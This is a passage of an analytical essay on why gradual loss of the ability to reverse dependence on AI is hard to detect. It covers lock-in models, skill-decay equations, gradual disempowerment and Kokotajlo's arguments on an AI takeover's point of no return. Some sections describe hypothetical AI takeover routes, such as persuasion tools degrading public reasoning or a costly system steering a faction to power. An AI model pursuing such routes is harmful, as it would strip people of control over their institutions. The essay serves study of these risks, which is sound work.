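# Why a Gradual Loss of Reversibility Is Hard to Detect, and Which Indicators Could Signal It

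## What it means for a change to become irreversible

Reversibility is the ability to return to an earlier arrangement, or to one as good, with no more money, effort and time than people would accept. A society can lose that ability in a day, as when a new dam floods a valley, or through a long series of small steps, none of which looks final to the people taking it. In recent years, concern about gradual loss has centred on the possibility that people hand over so much work and so many decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they can no longer take them back.

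A hypothetical insurance office has twelve clerks handling claims. In the first year it lets an AI system draft letters to customers, and a clerk reads each one before it goes out. If the letters turn out badly, the clerks can go back to writing them the next morning. Later the system sorts the incoming claims, then settles the small ones, then proposes amounts for the large ones. Before each move the manager asks whether the office could undo it, and each time it could. But the office stops hiring trainees because there is little left for them to do, and the older clerks retire or move on. After six years two of the twelve remain. Customers expect a decision within the hour, and the office has cut its prices to match competitors who made the same moves. The office can no longer handle claims by hand, although nobody decided to give that up.

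Each "yes" was correct at the time. The manager judged each step by the office as it was then, with ten or eleven experienced clerks, and had no reason to work out how hard the first step would be to undo after the fifth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes the same path for a whole economy. In its scenario, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, go on to supervise departments and supply chains, and end up so deep in essential infrastructure that halting them would cut off people's livelihoods. The paper gives no data for this, though each step of the delegation (handing a task or decision to an AI system) is ordinary enough.

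### Three ways of losing the way back

Let C(t) be the total burden, in money, delay and political damage, of restoring the earlier arrangement or one as good at time t. Let W(t) be the largest burden that anyone with the power to order the return would accept. The change is reversible as long as C(t) stays below W(t). Once C(t) exceeds W(t), the change is effectively irreversible. People could still undo it in principle, but no one with the power to do so would accept the burden.

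Some losses of reversibility are technical, meaning that the skill or equipment needed to undo the change is gone. In an office, for example, the two remaining clerks may be unable to train ten others while doing the work themselves, and the old filing software may no longer run on any machine the office owns. Such a loss is seldom permanent, since people can relearn skills and rebuild machines, so it mostly makes reversal slower.

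A change can also become irreversible for economic reasons, even if people with the necessary skills can still be hired. If settling a claim by hand costs thirty times as much as settling it with an AI system, and every competitor uses such a system, an office that returns to settling claims by hand will go bankrupt.

The loss can also be political. The money and skill to go back are available, but the people who could order the return will not do it. The manager who bought the system would have to admit a mistake, or a minister would have to face voters who like the quick service. Technical and economic losses raise C, while a political loss lowers W, so the two can become equal without either changing much.

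In real cases the three occur together. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people losing the skills they would need to take back control, shutdown becoming more harmful as livelihoods come to depend on the systems, and governments unable to remove AI from their armed forces because a rival would then outmatch them. Distinguishing the three is still useful because a remedy for one can fail against another. For example, keeping a reserve of trained clerks doesn't help if their manager will never call on them.

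C often grows through lock-in. A state is locked in when it persists because earlier choices make further choices of the same kind cheaper. Once the office has paid to connect its records to the AI system for sorting claims, letting the system settle claims as well costs almost nothing, while hiring a clerk costs as much as before. Even a diligent manager who thinks ahead can therefore keep choosing the system.

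W depends on whose willingness counts, and it can recover. A large insurer with spare staff could take back work that a small office could not, so the same change may be reversible for one but effectively irreversible for the other. A bad enough failure, such as a year of wrongly refused claims, can also make people willing to accept a reversal they had always turned down. "Effectively irreversible" is therefore a judgement about particular people at a particular time, and later events can overturn it.

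### Degrees of reversibility and the point of no return

Outside AI, the terms "reversibility" and "irreversibility" are used mostly in environmental research. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews that literature because the terms had become so prominent in work on climate tipping points, damaged ecosystems and melting ice. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) argues that writers on decision-making had defined both terms poorly, and proposes defining reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functions. Under this definition, reversibility is a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale.

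Verbruggen grades a change by how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how well something else could substitute for what people lost. Substitution is the hardest to judge because it depends on how much one values getting the very same thing back. Suppose the insurance office falls out with its AI supplier and moves to a rival. If what matters is settling claims quickly, the rival's system is a good substitute. But if what matters is having a person in the building who can look at a claim and overrule the machine, the rival's system doesn't replace what was lost. Much of the disagreement about whether dependence on AI is reversible is about which function matters, and people often choose one without saying so.

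Although reversibility comes in degrees, the term "point of no return" is still useful for planning. It means the time after which most of the ability to change the outcome is gone, whether or not anyone notices. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters to people planning careers in reducing AI risk is the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly. That day may come years before any visible milestone, such as a sudden jump in world output. Anyone choosing between a quick measure and a slow one needs at least a rough estimate of this date, because a project that takes ten years to produce results is useless if the chance to act ends in six.

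The point of no return is harder to date when the decline is slow. Suppose influence over an outcome starts at 100 percent and falls by five percentage points a year. Half of it is gone after ten years and nine tenths after eighteen. If two people agree that the point comes when "most" influence is lost, but one takes that to mean half and the other nine tenths, their dates will be eight years apart. If influence falls by fifty points a year, the gap is only about ten months. The notion therefore works well for fast declines, but for slow ones the date depends partly on the threshold chosen, and it is safer to think of a period of years in which the options narrow.

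### What a claim of irreversibility has to show

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) treats people having little influence and people never being able to regain it as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. Much writing on AI moves quickly from the first to the second. The paper is a failure-mode analysis, which examines what would have to go wrong at each stage of proposed routes to catastrophe. One outcome it covers is permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive, and may even live well, but no longer shape where civilisation is heading. Under the paper's definition, people must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not meet this definition.

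People keep the relevant kind of influence if they can in practice, through suitable institutions, set important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules under which the AI systems work. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every component. Reliance on a power grid, for example, does not by itself deprive a society of this influence. Switching off the grid would be ruinous, yet voters and regulators still decide who runs it, what customers pay and which power stations feed it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the grid to AI that people depend on too heavily to turn off. The comparison illustrates the harm of withdrawal well, but it gives weaker support to their further claim that people end up as passengers.

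Sienicki and Sienicki give each half of the definition its own symbol. H, a number between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is a conditional probability,

Q = P(not E | F),

where F is some hazardous process already under way, such as a steady build-up of delegation, and E is the permanent loss of meaningful influence. So Q is the chance that people keep their influence or win it back. Take two countries, both with H at 0.3. In one of them courts still overturn automated decisions, several firms could replace the main supplier, and parliament rewrites the rules every few years; Q might be 0.95. The other has the same institutions on paper, but no judge or official has the knowledge to use them, and Q might be 0.2. Someone who measured only present influence would find the two countries identical. (The figures are invented. Sienicki and Sienicki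 offer no calibrated scale for H and no estimate of Q.)

Low influence has often been temporary. British women could not vote in parliamentary elections in 1900, but they won a partial vote in 1918 and an equal one in 1928 because throughout that time they could still organise, petition, strike and refuse to obey. Their low H in 1900 was real and unjust, but it did not prove that their exclusion was irreversible. The opposite mistake is to assume that a change is reversible because people still appear to be in control. Five years into its changeover, the insurance office may still have a manager who signs off every large claim, even though no one there can tell whether the claims should be approved.

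Even a low Q only forecasts permanent loss, and a long wait without recovery does not establish it either. If people have failed to regain control by some date, Sienicki and Sienicki would have an analyst report just that failure, and call the loss irreversible only with an explanation of why the realistic ways back will stay closed. This rule is a sound way to prevent loose claims of irreversibility, but deciding which ways back are "realistic" raises all the questions about cost, delay and willingness again, now for a whole society. The evidence that every way back is closed will also probably be complete only after they have closed, when it can no longer help anyone.

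### Where the worry came from

David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). More research helps with the early lack of knowledge but not with the later difficulty of control.

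Collingridge called the late stage entrenchment, which Genus and Stirling link to the idea of lock-in that the economist Brian Arthur set out in 1989. One of Collingridge's examples, the hedging circle, shows how entrenchment can happen without any planner making an obvious error. Energy planners fear a shortage, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. Demand rises to meet the forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right. Smaller plants and better insulation then look riskier than building more large power stations, and they look riskier still after each round.

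He did not think the dilemma hopeless. He argued that when nobody can tell in advance which decisions will prove mistaken, it is wise to prefer those with a low "control cost", his term for what it costs to apply a remedy to a mistake, and to pursue several options at once. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times and heavy capital needs. Some later scholars find his contrast between early and late too simple. As Genus and Stirling report, they hold that technology and society shape each other throughout the process, which leaves room to change course partway. The insurance office example partly supports this view, since the office had a real choice every year for six years. But changing course partway requires someone to watch the combined effect of the steps, and nobody at the office was doing this.

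Collingridge's concern was that people would be unable to change a technology. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose the means to change anything. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. The argument does not assume a sudden leap in AI capability or a machine that seizes power. It starts from the observation that people influence these systems both through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems have so far needed people in order to work.

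A state that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them reasonably content, whatever its constitution provides. Firms need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create its songs and stories and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems take over the work and thinking in all three, people will lose this leverage, and explicit controls will weaken too. (They also propose ways of estimating how far this has gone.) C(t) may rise, but the larger problem concerns W(t), the willingness of those with the power to order a return, because on this argument most people drop out of that group. With earlier technologies, a public that disliked the results could withhold its labour, taxes or custom, but a sufficiently capable AI system could make up for the loss of all three.

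The argument depends on whether votes and laws would remain effective once that leverage is gone. They might, because governments already spend heavily on people they do not need as workers or soldiers, especially pensioners, who protect their position largely by voting. But today's pensioners live under institutions that developed while states needed most of their citizens, and they share those institutions with millions of people whom the state still needs. No country has yet sustained elections and courts for long without needing many of its citizens, so pensioners are only weak evidence of what would happen if almost everyone were in their position.

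The argument had reached a general audience by 19 October 2026, when CBS News covered gradual disempowerment in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, began with the new AI assistants that large technology companies release almost daily. One researcher in the story called the matter "a civilization-scale problem".

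## How a point of no return can pass without a visible sign

Whether a change is reversible depends on what would happen if people tried to go back, and ordinary records only cover periods when nobody tries. Two insurance offices might both settle claims with an AI system, at the same cost and speed and with the same number of complaints. One still employs eight people who could take the work back within a month, and the other employs none. Their monthly reports will match for as long as the AI system runs.

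An observer can still count the people who know the work, check whether the old software starts, and read the supplier's contract to see how quickly the office may leave, all without switching anything off. Each check covers only one of the things needed to go back, and the observer has to guess at the rest. For instance, eight trained people may be too few, or they may refuse. Managers mostly look at the monthly reports, which contain none of this information.

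### Hysteresis and delayed effects

A system shows hysteresis when undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change, because reversing it takes a larger push than causing it did. Suppose an office moves its claims to an AI system once the price falls below £10 a claim, the cost of having a clerk do the work. Two years later the price rises back above £10, to £12. The office stays with the AI system because it would now have to recruit and train clerks, and each claim settled by hand would cost £40 for the first few years. At any price between £10 and £40, an office therefore keeps whichever it already uses, clerks or AI.

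The effects of crossing a threshold can also take a long time to appear. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for species that are still present but will die out because of damage already done. In a hypothetical island wood whose trees live for 300 years, newly arrived goats eat every seedling, so no tree that dies is replaced. If the trees are of all ages, about one in 300 dies each year, and surveyors would find 93 percent of them still standing twenty years later. Counting seedlings would have revealed the problem in the first spring.

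An office that stops taking trainees keeps most of its experienced clerks for years, so the number of experienced clerks is a lagging indicator, a measure that moves only after the change it is meant to signal. The number of trainees falls much earlier.

On the island, the threshold and the point of no return are centuries apart. If people remove the goats after twenty years, the old trees will seed the ground again and the wood will recover. Recovery becomes impossible only when the last seed-bearing tree dies. The delay that hides the damage therefore also leaves time to repair it, provided somebody is counting seedlings. With AI, the time available would depend on how fast people lose a skill they no longer use and how fast they can relearn it.

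### A model of skill and delegation

In March 2026 Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, proposed a mathematical model of this process. H is human capability at some kind of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery). D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, and K is the capability of the AI on the same scale as H. One equation describes how skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

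The first term is learning, at speed α. People learn only from the share of the work they still do, 1 − D. The factor 1 − H slows learning near mastery, and H + ε makes it faster for people who already know something. The small number ε, which the authors set at 0.01, lets people relearn a little even from nothing, for example through formal training. The second term is forgetting, at speed β. Forgetting increases with how much skill people have and with the share of work delegated.

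The other equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K above H) and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they react. They also copy each other. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of the social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) keeps D between 0 and 1.

The two equations form a loop in which delegation reduces practice, skill falls, the AI's advantage grows and people delegate more. When K is below 1, the loop can end in either of two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). A line separates the combinations of skill and delegation that drift towards the first state from those that drift towards the second. Two societies just on either side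 of the line have almost the same skill and delegation, and for a while they change in almost the same way.

The model also has strong hysteresis. Park and colleagues traced its end state from two starting points across different values of K. People who start with high skill and little delegation stay close to full skill for every K below 1, while people who start with low skill and heavy delegation end with no skill at any K. So if people became dependent on a very good AI system, a later fall in its quality would not restore their skill, because even a poor system does better than people who can't do the work at all. Only a direct cut in delegation would help them regain it.

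The threshold in the paper comes from computer simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and an AI outage in 5 percent of the steps. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and under 0.05 at K = 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The paper's "enrichment paradox" is named after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey.

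### The fit to school test scores

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots who had come to rely on technology, but their main test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They used 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's rate of internet adoption as D. With a learning rate of 0.013, a forgetting rate of 0.004 and one factor to convert skill into PISA points, the model accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the scores.

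The PISA test provides almost no evidence about the threshold, because it used only the equation for skill, with D supplied from outside. When D is fixed at any value below 1, that equation has a single stable level of skill, which people approach wherever they start. The second stable state and the dividing line appear only when delegation responds to skill. The equation for that response was not tested against the PISA data, so even a perfect fit would leave the threshold untested. Park and colleagues largely accept this, writing that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

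The fit is also weaker than it looks. Internet adoption is a loose proxy for delegating mathematics to a machine, and hardly any of the period involved modern AI. The authors prefer their model to two simpler ones partly because it needs only three parameters, against 16 for exponential decay and 30 for a separate straight line in each country. But their model also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries, since countries such as Indonesia and Finland start at different levels. The authors leave these starting scores out of their own model's count but include them in the other two. Their model scores 521, against 547 and 541 for the others, on a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. Counting the starting scores would add about 69 points and put their model last.

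Newer scores, which were not available when the rates were fitted, allow a rough test. Where at least nine in ten people are online, the fitted rates imply a fall of four or five points in mathematics between 2022 and 2025. The OECD reported an average fall of 9 points across 35 member countries, which is in the same direction but about twice as large. Science scores did not change, and Chalkbeat (2026), an education news site, reported that mathematics scores were essentially flat in the United States, even though internet use there is among the highest in the world. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries and by 8 elsewhere over the decade to 2025. Heavier use of technology in richer countries could explain that gap, but so could many other differences between the two groups' schools.

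### How long recovery takes in the model

The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. The claim rests on an estimate that recovery from zero takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. With α at 0.05, regaining half of full skill would take 2,000 time units.

The estimate takes the speed of learning at the very bottom and treats it as if it lasted the whole way. In the equation, though, learning speeds up as skill returns, and at H = 0.1 it is already ten times as fast as at zero. With D = 0 the equation has an exact solution, and the time needed to climb from zero to a skill of H is

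t = [ln((H + ε)/(1 − H)) − ln ε] / [α(1 + ε)].

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 this comes to about 4.6/α, or 92 time units at α = 0.05, so the paper's figure is more than twenty times too high. A sensitivity test elsewhere in the same paper agrees with the shorter time. When the authors raised ε 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell only from 77.8 units to 28.0. If it really varied with 1/ε, it would have fallen 25-fold too. (The exact solution matches both figures to within 0.2 if the simulated recovery began at H = 0.01.)

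Recovery in the model can still be slow if α is small. With the value of 0.013 fitted to the PISA scores, and time in years, getting back to half of full skill would take about 350 years. This number probably does not describe relearning. Children start school with almost no mathematics and reach the level of a typical 15-year-old in about ten years, which would require an α near 0.5, some forty times the fitted value. But children have teachers who know mathematics, and a society that had completely lost a skill would have none. The PISA fit cannot show how fast such a society would relearn, because none of its countries lost mathematics and had to recover it. At the fitted forgetting rate, a society that delegated a skill completely for ten years would lose only about 4 percent of it.

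The other cause of slow recovery is continued delegation. At the paper's standard rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), people who start with no skill and keep delegating 90 percent of the work never exceed 0.2 percent of full skill. If they delegate half, they reach 41 percent, and if they delegate nothing, they recover fully. So in this model the lasting obstacle is that people keep delegating, and each of them has good reason to while K is above H and everyone else still uses the AI system. The obstacle is mostly unwillingness to stop, which a crisis or a law could change, and much less a loss of knowledge.

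### Where the threshold comes from

Without random variation, the state of full skill remains stable in the equations until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute their lower figure of 0.85 to random variation, which they say pushes some people over the dividing line early. But the simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10 percent of their work. At K = 0.85 and the standard rates, skill and delegation would both stay constant at a point on the dividing line near H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. People who start with less skill and more delegation than that are already on the side that leads to dependence, and would become dependent even without random variation. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on the starting levels of skill and delegation as well as on how good the AI was.

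Huang and Vishnoi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. In their model too, skill grows with practice and fades without it, while people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. They prove that the model has two stable states, separated by a line that shifts smoothly as the AI improves. Every starting combination of skill and delegation falls exactly on that line at some level of AI capability. A novice who delegates a little may cross it at a level that leaves an expert safe. If this is right, no single benchmark score could serve as a warning for everyone, and a society would pass its point of no return one group at a time.

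Their model also shows how good results can hide the loss. It measures error as the square of the distance from perfect work, so a learner with a skill of 0.4 who works alone has an error of 0.36. Suppose this learner has an AI system with a skill of 0.5 and ends up on the wrong side of the line. They eventually delegate everything, their own skill falls to zero, and their measured error is 0.25. A before-and-after comparison would show that their error had fallen by almost a third. Detecting the loss requires a comparison with what would have happened had they kept practising, in which case their error would have approached zero by then. (The model simplifies by assuming that everyone who practises reaches perfection.) Huang and Vishnoi also find that the period in which delegation seems beneficial can lengthen sharply as the AI improves.

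By Park and colleagues' own measure, AI passed the threshold in 2023 or 2024, but no general collapse of human skill has followed. They estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores by those of human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.86, or 0.83 on a less generous reading of its bar exam result, and GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024. Park and colleagues call these values upper bounds because tests may overstate what a system can do in real work.

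This doesn't refute the model, because the model doesn't set a fixed timescale. Complete delegation would halve skill in 35 weeks at the forgetting rate estimated for doctors who examine the bowel, but in about 170 years at the rate fitted to PISA scores. Almost anything that happened between 2023 and the end of 2026 would fit the model at some rate in that range. The PISA decline was smaller than the model implied, but the paper treats this miss as confirmation that calculator-level tools are safe.

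Evidence against the model would have to come from the two predictions that distinguish it from ordinary forgetting. The first is that skill drops suddenly as AI improves, so a smooth decline across many groups of workers would count against the model. The second is that people recover poorly after delegating almost everything, so the model would also lose support if they regained their skills about as readily as people who had delegated half. Testing either prediction means following people for years and regularly examining them without AI. Huang and Vishnoi propose a stricter test, in which researchers first estimate the dividing line from the examination results and then check whether learners on opposite sides of it move apart.

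Until someone does this, both models show only that a hidden threshold could exist. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the reception of another model on the same grounds, after it went viral as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. In that model, knowledge collapses only for certain parameter values, while for others capable AI coexists with a healthy stock of shared knowledge.

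### How long lock-in takes to recognise

Even an observer who knows exactly how a system works may recognise lock-in only long after it has happened. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of lock-in, in which two technologies compete for buyers, is simple enough to show how long. An earlier version appears in Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or technology B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. A buyer who prefers B gets a payoff of a + s·n(A) from choosing A and b + s·n(B) from choosing B. Here b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value that each of them adds. This buyer will nevertheless choose A once

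n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/s.

Suppose b − a is 10 and s is 0.5. A's lead over B then moves up and down at random, like a running count of heads minus tails, until one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead. If A gets that far ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A. Its lead can then only grow, and the market is locked in. Arthur showed that the market eventually locks in to one technology, but that nobody can predict which.

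Very little changes at the point of no return. When A's lead reaches 21, a buyer who prefers B gains only half a point by choosing A, and a subsidy of one point on B would win that buyer back. A hundred adopters later, A's advantage to such a buyer is 50.5 points. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies no longer affect buyers' choices after lock-in, because this advantage grows with every purchase. In this example, a timely subsidy would cost almost nothing, but someone would have to know when to offer it.

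The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that technology A has locked in when a buyer who prefers B adopts A. Someone who knew every buyer's preference would notice this immediately, but in the sales figures it looks like any other sale of A.

Now take an observer who sees only the sales. Before lock-in a share p of buyers choose A, and afterwards all of them do. The observer starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that lock-in has already happened, and then sees n buyers in a row choose A. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift a belief, the odds in favour of lock-in are now

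(0.01/0.99) × (1/p)ⁿ.

The observer needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 percent sure. The table shows how many choices of A in a row that takes. The last column assumes the run began just as the lead reached 21, and shows how many points of subsidy would then be needed, at the end of the run, to make B as attractive as A to a buyer who prefers B.

| Share choosing A before lock-in | Choices of A in a row needed | Subsidy needed by then |
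|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 11 | 6 |
| 90 percent | 72 | 36.5 |
| 99 percent | 751 | 376 |

The more behaviour before lock-in resembled behaviour after it, the later people find out that lock-in has happened, and the harder it is to reverse by then. If half of all insurers were still choosing human clerks and then every one of them chose AI, people would soon suspect that something had changed. If nine in ten were already choosing AI, the disappearance of the last real alternative would look like more of the same. At one large contract a month, observing 72 choices would take six years. Gradual change tends to be like the second case, since most people have already switched by the time the rest lose the option.

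The observer could learn more by asking buyers which technology they would choose if both were equally common. A single buyer who chose A but honestly answered "B" would settle the question. In practice the answers can mislead, because people's tastes shift towards what they use every day, and some will say they prefer a human clerk but not be willing to pay for one. Even so, the survey would measure preferences that sales figures leave out.

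In *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008) replaced the two kinds of buyer in Arthur's model with a continuous range of tastes, in which most people lean only slightly one way. The sharp barrier then became a band. They called a market locked in when its chance of returning to equal shares fell below 0.01 percent, but acknowledged that this cutoff was arbitrary and that the point of lock-in would be hard to find in real data. In their model, lock-in lasted only while adoption kept adding to a technology's value. When they switched that effect off, the market drifted back towards equal shares. A lock-in that looks permanent may therefore end when its cause does, so an observer who understands the cause can judge whether it will last better than one who only counts choices.

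The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In Roedenbeck and Nothnagel's summary, they argue that if a better alternative exists, some entrepreneur can make money by breaking the old pattern, and if nobody can, the existing technology is the best available. This objection is strong when customers would pay to avoid the loss. If AI systems handled claims badly, for example, a firm with human clerks could win business. The objection is weaker for public goods, such as a population's continued ability to check what its government's systems are doing, because no firm can sell that ability to individual customers.

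### Economic growth as a late sign

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the point of no return may well come before AI accelerates world output (GDP). Many people expect AI's importance to show in the economy before anything irreversible happens.

Kokotajlo argues that faster economic growth and a point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays, so they may not arrive together. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers in many industries, and firms have to design products and build factories. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Kokotajlo also describes AI persuasion tools that damage public reasoning so badly that people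 can no longer agree on what to do, and rival powers that keep their best systems off the market.

Kokotajlo points to European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks it was already clear by then whose power would prevail. Yet growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, but this one shows that a single statistic can change little during an enormous shift in power, though people on those coasts could see signs of the shift, such as the forts.

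Kokotajlo also answers several objections. One is that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least concrete. He replies that he would rather have a vague measure of what matters than a precise measure of something else, and he hopes people can find better proxies. Another is that large commercial uses of AI will probably come before any point of no return, so the market value of AI companies could serve as a sign. He agrees that this would be considerably better than GDP. A third is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some acceleration in economic growth should come first. He replies that faster growth would require AI to automate perhaps 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then it may also be able to do at least one of the dangerous things.

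In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano reasoned that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could put each generation to work before a substantially better one arrived. Christiano also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes this objection seriously.

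Most of Kokotajlo's scenarios are fairly sudden. When people delegate gradually, Christiano's order seems more likely, because firms hand work to AI when it is profitable, and the gains show up in output along the way. But GDP would still be a poor warning sign. An economy that kept enough trained people to take the work back would grow at nearly the same rate as one that kept none, perhaps slightly slower because of the cost of employing them.

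## Why people inside the process tend not to notice it

Some signs of lost reversibility are in plain view. Anyone in the insurance office could have counted the trainees. But the people best placed to do so worked there every day, which made them unlikely to count or to worry about a low number.

### A moving sense of what is normal

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they remember, and the memory they use can be short. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how short it is for weather. They counted how many of 2.18 billion Twitter posts, sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the local average for that time of year in 1981–1990.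 Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could test whether people still remarked on an unusually warm or cold week after living through several unusual years.

In cold seasons, people at first posted more about the weather when a week was 3°C colder than the old average. Where such cold had recurred for more than five years in a row, they no longer did. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather from two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

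People might have stopped remarking on the cold because they had bought better coats and no longer minded it. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, which suggests that people were unhappy in conditions they no longer found strange.

When people's sense of what is normal trails a few years behind the present, it can hide a steady change of any size. If the share of claims decided by a person falls by five percentage points a year, and staff compare the present with four years ago, they will always sense a fall of 20 points, whether the total fall so far is 20 points or 80. Moore and colleagues found much the same when they applied their estimate to a projection of American temperatures in this century under high emissions. The warming was very large relative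 to 1981–2010 but barely above zero relative to what people would remember, and 26 percent of years would seem cooler than normal.

The finding covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think that people may find it harder to get used to storms or floods. Institutions also differ from people because they keep files, so a manager could look up how many trainees the office had in its first year. But someone has to think to look, and staff turnover further reduces how much of the office's past its staff remember. For example, a clerk who joined in the fourth year has never seen the office work without the AI system.

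*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports an experiment closer to institutional life. People whose task was to catch cheating criticised it less when it grew slowly than when it began abruptly. The result deserves little weight until others repeat it, because there are doubts about the data in some of Francesca Gino's work. On the website Many Co-Authors, her co-authors report what they know about the origin of the data in their joint papers, including this one.

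Seeing the whole record at once makes a slow change easier to notice, but people can still misjudge its impact because of how the record is displayed. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both. Among 766 people, those who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. With records from five real lakes and 235 people, the difference was 0.49 standard deviations.

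Another experiment, with 392 people, suggests why. Liu and colleagues generated graphs of both kinds with a constant rate of change, then asked whether the graph contained a point where the pattern changed. Of those who saw the lake record, 73 percent said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The people who saw the lake record also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed change. A statistical model built to find such points as well as possible also tended to classify a run of unfrozen winters as a sudden shift, whereas it could attribute a slow rise in temperature to ordinary variation between years.

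An institution could also keep yes-or-no records, such as whether any clerk overruled the AI system in a given month. These records would probably make a slow change easier to notice, but they would be a poor way to date a point of no return, even if everyone agreed on the date. The effect may be weaker in practice, since the participants saw eighty years in one sitting and people in an office see one month at a time.

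### The individual gain from not checking

People who do notice a change may still have good reason to go along with it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice between checking an AI system's output and accepting it without checking. Checking takes time and often expertise, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. A user who stops checking therefore saves effort immediately and seldom sees any harm. Users who mainly want to get more work done can end up accepting almost everything. They find few errors because they don't look for them, so they keep trusting the system.

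Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here, cooperating means checking when the task requires it. Let T be a user's payoff from skipping the checks while the other user does them, R the payoff when both check, P the payoff when neither does, and S the payoff from being the only one who checks. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

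T > R > P > S.

Hila gives no figures, but a made-up case shows where such payoffs could come from. Ten insurers share a database of past claims, and each adds one AI-written report a week. Checking a report takes the insurer that adds it three hours. If a report goes unchecked, each of the ten insurers, including the one that added it, later loses an average of one hour to the report's errors.

| What the insurers do | Hours lost per week by one insurer |
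|---|---|
| It skips the check, the other nine check (T) | 1 |
| All ten check (R) | 3 |
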